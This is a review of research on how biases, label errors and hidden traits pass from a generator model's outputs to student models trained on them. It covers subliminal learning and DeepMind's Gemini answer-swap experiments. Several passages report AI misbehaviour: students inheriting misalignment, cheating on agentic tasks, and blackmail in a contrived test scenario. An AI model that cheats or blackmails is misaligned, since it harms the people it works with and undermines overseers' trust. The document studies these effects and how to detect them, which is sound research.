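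Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the name of the concept. They corrected 20.8% of the errors in which the model had reported more than 90% confidence. Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since each label is either right or wrong, about 6.5 labels in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right, and 4.8 from right to wrong.

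The models responded to definitions, including wrong ones. When given a definition from another dataset, they under-flagged posts by 7 to 12 percentage points if the definition was narrow and over-flagged them by 9 to 13 points if it was broad. One wrong definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the right one (82.6%). The models' average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so discarding low-confidence labels would not catch a mismatched definition.

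Kotte tested three models with four prompts on a set of tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. The models underestimated that share with every prompt, giving estimates from 25.0% to 53.9%, because they all labeled opposed tweets as neutral.

Revising a prompt can help more when the original didn't define the concept. In a worked example from *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, a model rates how specific students' study goals are. Seven of its first ten scores were one point too high and none were too low. Its explanation called one goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", which mixes specificity with two other qualities. Revising the prompt raised agreement with the experts from 0.222 to 0.894, where 1 is perfect. This is a teaching example with ten conversations, but Nakamura and colleagues also found that clarifying a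 vague codebook increased agreement between models and people.

### Classifiers trained on the labels

In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) measured how such labels affect a student model. They trained RoBERTa on the same texts with either the original reference labels or labels from Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. The datasets cover film reviews (IMDB), product categories (Ecommerce), political stances (Manifestos) and hateful or offensive tweets (Toxic). Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, which averages F1 across classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

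| Labels from | IMDB | Ecommerce | Manifestos | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 93.8 / 93.8 | 96.3 / 96.2 | 83.6 / 79.4 | 91.1 / 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.3 / 93.3 | 66.1 / 66.6 | 66.0 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.0 / 92.9 | 92.7 / 92.9 | 71.5 / 60.6 | 83.9 / 56.5 |

For film reviews, the source of the labels hardly mattered. On Manifestos and Toxic, where some classes are rare, macro-F1 fell much further than accuracy, and Lu and Smith found that both the generator and the student did badly on the rare classes. The larger generator improved results greatly on product categories but worsened them on Toxic. Predictions also became less stable. On Manifestos, 82% of the student's predictions were the same in all five runs with reference labels, but only 30% were the same with labels from the 7B model.

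The students also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the student's expected error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\big]$$

Here *P* is the true distribution of labels for a given text, *P*ₛ is the generator's, *P̂* is the student's, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. More labelled texts bring the student closer to the generator, which shrinks the right-hand term, but they don't change the distance between the generator and the truth.

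Training on model labels can still work well. Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, had three open models label news sentences for biased wording, then trained RoBERTa on the majority label for about 34,000 of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, RoBERTa scored 0.662 on the main test set. The three models that produced the labels scored between 0.569 and 0.614, and their majority vote scored 0.639. A classifier trained on about 3,000 human labels scored only slightly higher than RoBERTa, at 0.678. Presumably RoBERTa averaged out some of the random errors in the models' labels.

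But the student trained on model labels was more sensitive to irrelevant details. When the researchers swapped one minority group for another in a sentence, the student's label stayed the same 85.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the classifier trained on human labels. They trained each classifier only once, so the smaller differences here may not replicate.

### Separating the model's errors from the task's

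Some disagreement with the reference labels is unavoidable, because the task itself is ambiguous. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a way to estimate how much. Their method is for ordered labels, such as scores from 1 to 4. An error of one step is a *boundary* error, and an error of two or more is a *conceptual* one. Two people who did not help create the reference labels then annotate a small sample. If people make a given type of error at rate *h* and the model at rate *m*, the part of the model's error rate that the method attributes to the task is

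$$\frac{h}{h+m}\,m$$

and the rest is specific to the model. If people make boundary errors on 20% of items and the model on 30%, then 12 points come from the task and 18 from the model.

The researchers applied this method to four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher builds on what a student said. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the improvement was in the model-specific part. The part attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers take this as support for the method, but the formula makes such a result likely. If the model in the example had made errors on 40% of items instead of 30%, the task's part would have risen only from 12 to 13.3 points. The formula also uses only error rates, so it doesn't account for whether people and the model make errors on the same items. If a model were as accurate as people, the formula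 would still attribute half of its errors to the model.

The method is also limited as a way to find bias in a training set. It classifies errors from the task as "systematic" and errors from the model as "random", but a model-specific error can be perfectly regular. It also measures only the size of an error, not its direction. In the study-goals example, the seven inflated scores would all count as boundary errors, the milder type, even though they all erred in the same direction.

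## How fine-tuning passes systematic errors to the student

A student can recover from many random errors in its training data, but it learns systematic errors along with the task. This follows from the supervised fine-tuning loss, which is lowest when the student gives each answer as often as it appears in the data.

### What the loss rewards

Take all the training examples with the same prompt *x*, or with prompts so similar that the student can't tell them apart. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the share of them that have the answer *y*. The student's average loss on these examples is

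$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The entropy *H*(*p*) measures how varied the answers in the data are, and training the student doesn't change it. The KL term is zero only when the student gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the data.

Suppose 60% of the labels for one kind of post are correctly "inoffensive" and 40% are wrongly "offensive". A student that gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. Raising that probability to 0.9 increases the loss to 0.98. Training therefore pushes the student away from giving the correct label a probability above 0.6, that label's share of the data.

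Random errors therefore average out only in the sense that they rarely change which label is most probable. The ideal student still assigns wrong labels a probability equal to their frequency in the data. Systematic errors can also change which label is most probable.

### When the top answer flips

Let the biased share γ be the fraction of the training set made up of biased generated data. Suppose people labelled the rest correctly, and the generator wrongly labels one subgroup's inoffensive posts "offensive" at a rate *e*. If the generator labelled the same fraction γ of that subgroup's inoffensive posts, then a fraction γ*e* of those posts have the wrong label.

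With *e* = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, that share is 0.40. The student's most probable label is still correct, though its probabilities are far from those that correct labels would give. With γ = 0.7, the share is 0.56 and the most probable label is wrong. The change happens at γ = 1/(2*e*), which is 0.625 here. If the generator were wrong less than half the time, the most probable label would stay correct even with γ = 1.

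How much a user notices these errors depends on how the student picks its answers. A classifier usually outputs its top label, while a chatbot usually samples. The table uses the temperature formula for sampling in both cases.

| Biased share γ | Wrong labels in the data | Wrong top labels | Wrong when sampled at temperature 1 | Wrong when sampled at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 12% |
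| 0.7 | 56% | 100% | 56% | 77% |

A classifier can therefore completely hide a bias in its training data or make it much worse. This would be hard to detect from overall statistics. If the subgroup writes a tenth of the posts, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset only from 4.0% to 5.6%.

Real fine-tuning breaks several of the assumptions behind this example:

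- The generator's error rate varies from post to post, so the labels flip for some of the subgroup's posts before others.
- If the generator also wrote the posts, the student may learn to tell them from human ones and make the error mainly on text that looks generated.
- Most prompts appear only once. The student has to generalise from similar ones, and a large model can also memorise individual wrong labels. *Shape of Thought* (2025) cites evidence that networks learn consistent patterns before they fit specific errors, so the result depends on when training stops.
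- The student starts from a base model with tendencies of its own, and a short round of fine-tuning may not fully replace them.

### Experiments with random and regular errors

By the argument above, random errors in fewer than half of the labels should never change the top answer in a two-way choice. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested this by randomly flipping positive and negative labels on Yelp reviews. GPT-2's accuracy was 91.3% with clean labels, 90.7% with 20% of them flipped and 75.5% with 40% flipped. For Qwen2, a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 94.4%, 90.7% and 57.7%. The results fit the argument fairly well at 20% but poorly at 40%, where the correct label's lead is small and a student with limited data can easily miss it. The results are also uneven, since Llama-2 scored slightly higher with 30% of the labels flipped than with none.

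Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and systematic label errors at the same rate. Their student, Laya, is a small model that picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. They replaced some of the labels in 2,818 Qwen-written examples with wrong ones, trained Laya on the result, and tested it on 1,065 examples with unaltered labels. When trained without added errors, Laya scored 86.9%.

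| Labels replaced | Replaced with | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20% | A random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40% | A random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20% | The option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

At a 20% error rate, systematic errors lowered performance more than twice as much as random errors did, and nearly as much as random errors at a 40% rate. Each result comes from a single training run. Khan and Misri used the test examples to identify the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap.

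About 80% of the labels were still correct in both 20% conditions, so in theory neither should have changed the student's top answers. Presumably the errors changed its answers on texts it was already unsure about. The student's average confidence also fell below its accuracy in every run with added errors, as one would expect if errors shift the probabilities before they change the top answer. Part of that drop may come from the calibration step, which used some of the altered labels.

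These experiments used artificial errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) studied the errors that language models actually make when they mark the names of people, places, drugs and so on in a text. The table gives F1 scores on correctly labelled test sets for a student trained on correct labels, the same kind of student trained on the generator's labels, and the generator itself. The datasets are ordered by how much the generated labels lowered the student's score.

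| Dataset | Student, correct labels | Student, generated labels | Difference | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | −16.5 | 66.2 |
| CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | −14.2 | 74.2 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | −10.4 | 83.5 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | −9.4 | 73.4 |

The students trained on generated labels all scored within about three points of the generator, well below what they could have scored with correct labels. If the generator's errors had been random, the students should have closed more of that gap. The simplest explanation is that the students copied the generator's mistakes, though similar scores don't prove it.

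### Why more data doesn't remove the bias

Lu and Smith's split of the student's error suggested that extra generated labels bring a student closer to the generator but not to the truth. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, proved a version of this for a type of regression. In their setting, a "teacher" with a fixed bias plays the generator's role and supplies the values that the student learns to predict. They constructed problems in which the student's error stays above a fixed level regardless of how much data there is or how carefully the developer tunes the student. They did not prove that every biased teacher has this effect.

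In the proposed fix, the teacher estimates the student's errors instead of supplying answers. It learns to do this from separate examples with correct labels. Suppose the right value is 10 and the teacher's estimates are always 20% too low. A student that copies the teacher learns 8 and stays there. Under the new method, a student that starts at 0 is off by 10, the teacher estimates the error as 8, and the student moves to 8. The student is now off by 2, which the teacher estimates as 1.6, so the student moves to 9.6. After another round it is at 9.92.

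In the problems that Yamamoto and Wainwright constructed, this method's error shrinks towards zero as the amount of correctly labelled data grows, about as fast as any method's could. The method works because the teacher still detects the error, though it underestimates its size. If the teacher detected no error in a subgroup's labels, it would estimate 0 and the student would never change.

They also tested the method on photos of ten kinds of object, which they blurred or pixelated to make the student's images differ from the teacher's. Copying the teacher worked slightly better when the distortion was light, but the repair worked better when it was heavy, especially if the teacher was a very small network and therefore more biased.

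None of these experiments used language models, and the method would be awkward to apply to such models because it requires correct labels for some of the data and a teacher that the developer can retrain in every round. A developer who buys answers from a commercial model usually has no correct labels to check them against and cannot retrain the model.

### Passive inheritance

The errors described so far were in answers to the task the student was learning. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) studied what else a student picks up from generated data when nobody has chosen the samples to steer it. They call this *passive inheritance*.

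Researchers had two models, LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, each answer the 52,000 prompts of the Alpaca dataset, which cover general topics and aren't meant to bring out any particular trait. They then trained three students (LLaMa2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and LLaMa2-13B) on each set of answers for one pass. They measured the length, readability and vocabulary of the students' answers, along with social bias, toxicity and how well the students' confidence matched their accuracy.

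The table shows three of these properties. Length is the average over 100 test prompts. Toxicity is the probability of a toxic output across 25 continuations of prompts chosen to provoke toxicity. The bias score comes from BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, and is the average of six categories such as age, gender and disability. A score of 0 means no bias.

| Student | Trained on answers from | Length (tokens) | Toxicity | BBQ bias |
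|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | (before training) | 197 | 80% | 6.9 |
| | LLaMa2-7B | 191 | 69% | 6.9 |
| | Mixtral | 330 | 89% | 5.9 |
| LLaMa2-13B | (before training) | 199 | 72% | 11.1 |
| | LLaMa2-7B | 257 | 92% | 9.2 |
| | Mixtral | 285 | 93% | 10.5 |
| Mixtral | (before training) | 148 | 70% | 11.4 |
| | LLaMa2-7B | 346 | 99% | 7.3 |
| | Mixtral | 134 | 81% | 12.7 |

Some of the changes are large, but in many cases the student does not simply inherit the teacher's bias. Mixtral's bias score fell almost to that of LLaMa2-7B after training on LLaMa2-7B's answers, but LLaMa2-7B became slightly less biased after training on answers from the more biased Mixtral. The averages also hide some sharp changes, such as the rise in LLaMa2-13B's score for disability from 7.7 to 13.9 after training on answers from LLaMa2-7B, whose own score was 5.7.

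LLaMa2-7B's answers averaged 197 tokens and Mixtral's averaged 148, yet each model wrote more than 300 after training on the other's answers. The original averages come from the test prompts, so the training answers, which the models wrote for the Alpaca prompts, may have been longer. Training may also have made the models worse at ending their answers.

Toxicity rose in five of the six combinations. Shimabucoro and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning on ordinary helpful data can make a model forget its safety training. Mixtral became more toxic even after training on its own answers, which fits that explanation better than the idea that a student inherits toxicity from the model that generated its data.

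Much of this would not have shown up on standard benchmarks. On seven tests of reasoning and common sense, the LLaMa2 students' average scores changed by less than two points, though Mixtral lost 4.6 points after training on the smaller model's answers.

These results are consistent with the loss argument, which only covers prompts like those in the training set. Presumably few of the Alpaca answers said much about disability, so the loss did little to determine how the students should handle it. Their answers on such questions depend on how the base model generalises from the training data, and a trait can even pass from teacher to student through data that seems unrelated to it.

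### How much comes from the base model

Shimabucoro and colleagues had their student models judge which of two answers was better. Training a student on another model's data brought its choices closer to that model's, but the student's base model influenced them more than the data did. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment called *cross-tuning* to separate the two influences.

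The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on the instruction datasets that go with them, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases. These are systematic departures from rational judgement, such as the framing effect, where "90% survival" sounds better than "10% mortality". Each test compares a neutral prompt with one that contains a trigger. To test anchoring, for example, they asked the model how much to allocate for some purpose, and in the trigger version they first asked whether it would be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores mean the model shows the usual human bias.

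Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same base had more similar bias scores than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases depend more on the base than on the data. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are cleanly separated and around 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. A finer analysis, with a separate score for each test scenario, gave 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the data. Both of those results were statistically significant, so the instruction data also affected the biases.

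However, all of these scores are close to zero. The average distance between two models' sets of scores was 1.18 for models with the same base model and 1.33 for models with different ones. The base model explains more of the variation than the instruction data does, but a lot of the variation comes from neither. Some of it is chance, since a different random seed could move some biases from near zero to much higher values.

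The design has two other limits. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so an effect of the base model could come from any of these. The researchers also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained only a small set of added weights, which may have reduced the influence of the data. The models in their second comparison also grouped by base model, and neither limit applies there. That comparison used fully fine-tuned versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT.

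*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about geopolitical bias. Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, four from Chinese companies, two from American ones and one from France. Each model read short accounts of a conflict between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. To rule out a preference for whichever country came first, they swapped the countries' roles and also asked which had acted *less* justifiably.

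Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base model was close to neutral on China, at −0.15 in log-odds, while its chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven families, the chat version moved towards favouring the developer's country or region, which for the Western models means away from China. The exception was 01.AI's Yi, a Chinese model that moved away from China. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. With so few families, the six-of-seven count could be chance (*p* = 0.125), although a test that also considers the size of the shifts gives *p* = 0.032.

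Qwen's preference also depended on the prompt. Telling the model to be neutral cut the preference by about half. When the model explained its reasoning before choosing, the preference fell to +0.84 and its final choices split almost evenly.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the three cases where Itzhak and colleagues report scores for the untuned models, those scores were also close to neutral. On one test of whether beliefs distort logical judgement, OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 after each was fine-tuned on its own instruction data. So in both studies the bias became visible during post-training. Itzhak and colleagues add that the base model largely determines which biases appear. Bladon and Bent couldn't test this because they never fine-tuned one model on another's data. They accept that the base models may have hidden preferences that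 their questions didn't reveal.

The subject of a bias may matter too, since post-training data can contain explicit opinions about countries, whereas few instruction datasets are designed to teach anchoring. But Bladon and Bent's result is weak evidence about generated data in particular, because post-training also includes human feedback and safety training, and the companies don't disclose enough to separate their effects. Training a Western base model on Qwen's post-training data, and Qwen's base model on a Western company's, would show how much of the +2.91 comes from the data.

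## Traits passed on by data that does not visibly show them

A student model can acquire a trait of the model that generated its training data, even when the data has no apparent connection with that trait. Checking the dataset may therefore miss the problem, though it might catch stereotypes or wrong labels. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that traits can pass through lists of numbers, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026.

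### Learning to like owls from numbers

Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), models trained on GPT-4.1's numbers named its assigned favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control model trained on numbers from a model with no assigned favourite.

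The control is necessary because training on numbers can itself change a model's favourite animal. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even training on data from a generator with no preference shifted the probabilities of such traits.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with code and with step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. One student also became misaligned after training on a misaligned generator's mathematical reasoning, even though the researchers had kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

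They also read the data and asked language models to classify it, but neither method reliably found traces of the traits. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a model with a preference for pandas from numbers generated by a control. The classifier scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

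A search can miss hidden references to a trait, so training different student models on the same data is a better test. If the numbers meant "owl", any capable model should be able to learn the preference from them. But numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of a GPT-4.1 nano student and not those of a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, says that teacher and student must have "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

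### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on any of the generator's outputs moves the student towards the generator, as long as both started from the same weights. To see why, suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. Its score on a numbers task is *a* + 0.1*b*, and *b* also controls the strength of its preference for owls. Raising *b* to 1 produces a generator that prefers owls and scores 0.1 on the numbers task.

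A student with both weights at 0 learns to match that score. With a squared-error loss of ½(score − 0.1)² and a step size of 1, the first step raises *a* by 0.1 and *b* by 0.01. The student now has a slightly stronger preference for owls, though it was trained only on numbers. If the student came from a different base model whose score was *a* − 0.1*b*, the same step would lower *b* by 0.01.

In general, let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the generator. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The generator's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and a step of size η moves the student's weights by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the generator's own change is

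$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the generator. A student with a different starting point has a different *J*, so this guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem gives little information about how far the student moves. In the toy example, the student's score after one step is 0.101, which is almost right, so training nearly stops with *b* at 0.01 instead of 1. The theorem also assumes that the generator's weights have changed. In the owl experiment, the generator had the same weights as its student and differed only in its prompt, so the theorem applies only by analogy.

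In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) ran an experiment closer to the theorem's assumptions. They fine-tuned models to prefer pictures of a particular animal, then had them write numbers in response to images of geometric shapes. Student models trained on those numbers chose the animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students did.

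*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for prompted generators. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the generator's internal activations in roughly one direction, and training a student on the numbers it writes shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When the researchers removed that direction while the generator wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed over half of the trait.

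This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues added the corresponding direction to an untrained model and measured how much its preferences changed. The size of the change correlated at 0.75 with how strongly students acquired the preference. Adding the direction had no effect for four of the animals, including rabbits and frogs, and students did not acquire a preference for any of those four.

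### The dispute over LoRA

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's weights fixed and adds to each adapted weight matrix the product of two thin, trained matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning can change a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,000. A lower rank allows fewer independent changes.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on this restriction. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists from a cat-loving generator. Before training, the model named cats 9.5% of the time.

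| LoRA rank | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 8 | 39.0% |
| 32 | 12.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |

For other animals, the effect peaked at other ranks, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The rank-8 student had trained with a system prompt that called it Qwen. When the researchers tested it with one that called it ChatGPT, the share of answers naming cats fell from 39.0% to 1.0%.

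Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied directly to Nief and colleagues in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, published in November. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the preference passed strongly to students at every rank tested and to the fully fine-tuned student.

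So LoRA makes the effect appear with much less data, but the effect can occur without LoRA. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each setting, so 87% shows how large the effect can get, not what a developer should expect. Their reply also doesn't remove the dependence on the system prompt.

The extra data must be new. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times left the higher-rank students with a weaker preference than two passes over 25,800 lists did. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, whereas with a large one it is simpler to learn the pattern that produced the data, which includes the generator's preference. If they are right, a developer can't judge such a dataset without knowing how much of it a student will see and how the student will be trained.

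### Which traits transfer

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the original result in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Gemma3-4B, but found almost no effect in Ministral-8B. Results also varied widely within one model. A Qwen student chose Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. However, students trained on data from generators with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), more complex behaviour also transferred, including a tendency to cheat on agentic tasks, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

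A student model may pick up the topic of a generator's attitude without the attitude itself. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from generators that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving generator named cats in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating one in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, by contrast, students of the generator that loved it named it as their favourite 65% of the time, and students of the one that hated it only 3%.

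The effect also appeared in pictures. Amjith and colleagues used the student models from the cat experiments to process the prompts for an image generator, which then drew cats more often than it did with the original model. On prompts such as "An animal I love", the share of cat pictures rose by 16.5 percentage points with students of the cat-loving model and by 7.8 points with students of the cat-hating one.

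### Swapping the answers in Gemini's training data

Subliminal learning seems to need closely related models, so it is more of a concern when developers train on data from an earlier version of their own model, as Beam's developers did, than when they buy answers from another company. A second line of work, on Google's Gemini models, deals with traits that pass between models with different starting points.

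In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave pretrained Gemini models only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These models scored much like the finished products on a range of safety tests, so the traits the tests measured came mostly from pretraining and SFT. The team also found that deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait is often a poor way to remove it.

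To find out why, Google DeepMind studied three traits in June 2026. These were date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that documents from 2026 are really from 2026, blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressions of negative emotion. The team took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model from another developer. They trained copies of the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these same prompts, with answers from a different source for each copy. Since only the answers changed, any difference between the trained models had to come from the answers.

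Date confusion and blackmail appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from the original Olmo data. The Olmo answers weren't a special case, since answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, didn't produce either trait. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and it hardly depended on which model answered them.

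The team next looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, they selected prompts that mention dates, and for blackmail, prompts that involve role-play. Each group made up roughly 5% to 10% of the data.

| Relevant prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present, almost unchanged |

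The last two rows show different results, even though the student never sees Gemini's answers to the relevant prompts in either case. If a developer deletes every prompt about dates, the loss no longer constrains how the student treats dates, so the student generalises from Gemini's other answers. Those may contain milder forms of the same habit, such as a general distrust of what the user provides. Replacing the answers instead gives the student examples of a different behaviour.

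The trait survived when the relevant prompts were deleted, so the DeepMind researchers go too far in calling those prompts necessary for it as well as sufficient. The presence of other answers removed the trait. The team doesn't know whether a student trained without the prompts acquires the trait by adopting a whole Gemini-like character or by simpler generalisation from milder examples.

Blackmail was also easier to trigger than date confusion. When the team replaced a random share of Olmo's answers with Gemini's, date confusion rose roughly in proportion, while a small share was enough to cause blackmail. Blackmail also increased when the team used Gemini's answers to a set of safety prompts that made up less than 1% of the data. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, a tendency that many kinds of examples could teach.

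They count these results against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different initial weights. This argument is fairly strong, though two models from one company might still be "behaviourally matched" in the sense of the *Nature* paper. Simple copying of traits also fits the scores badly, because the students showed less date confusion than their generator but *more* blackmail. The targeted swaps are further evidence against subliminal learning, since date confusion came most strongly from prompts about dates, whereas owl preferences came from numbers unrelated to owls.

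An open replication used generator and student models from different companies, which makes subliminal learning an even less likely explanation. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model that blackmails almost every time in one version of the scenario, answered 20,000 Olmo prompts. After training on its answers, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in 26% of trials, up from 5%. Deleting the 4% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%, but replacing the answers to those prompts with a Qwen model's answers cut it to 9%. The behavior did not transfer to a small Qwen base model.

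Negative emotion also transferred, in this case from the older Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen base model. The student expressed more distress than one trained on a Llama model's answers, even after a filter removed every answer with detectable negative emotion. Most of the distress was mild. In the Gemini experiments, the choice of generator made little difference to this trait. The results may differ because Gemma 3 27B is unusually prone to distress.

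### Finding the topic of a hidden bias

If a bias passes between unrelated models, the data presumably contains some meaning that both can learn from, even if no single answer shows it clearly. Earlier researchers built datasets of this kind to study what they called phantom transfer. They assigned a generator model a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, had it answer ordinary prompts, and filtered out the answers that referred to the preference. Student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers.

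In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) looked for the topic in the dataset as a whole. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt. They averaged these differences over the dataset, then found the 20 terms whose embeddings were closest to the average.

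Averaging many answers can reveal a bias that is invisible in any single one. Suppose the bias shifts each answer's embedding by 0.05 in some direction, while answers normally vary in that direction with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is almost impossible to detect in one answer, but the average of 10,000 independent answers has a standard error of only 0.01, a fifth of the shift.

For one dataset that GPT-4.1 wrote with a bias towards the United Kingdom, the closest words included "telly", "bloke" and "Brits". Jürß and Liò scored the method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect identification and 0 for chance. The best of several variants scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and could use a clean version of that model for comparison. When they used other models for comparison, the best score was 0.46. Some variants did no better than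 chance when the generator was unknown.

The method usually identifies a broad category, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò tested it only on datasets in which every answer came from a biased generator, so a bias in a small part of the data might be harder to find. They also had a clean comparison model, because they could remove the generator's preference by removing an instruction. A developer worried about a generator's own habits has no version of the generator without those habits.

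An alternative is to examine the student instead of the data. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for the trait in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the student's weights, and does not require the trait to be known in advance. Removing the direction it identified weakened the trait and left performance on the training task intact. Unlike a check of the data, this method works only after the student has been trained.

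## Gender and cultural bias: effects by task and over repeated rounds

Unlike a preference for owls, social bias in a student model can do harm, for instance if the model recommends lower salaries for women than for men. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation*, measured how such biases change when a language model writes part of the training data. Most of their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B as both the generator and the student, and they tested it on ten tasks. The final version of the study appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing.

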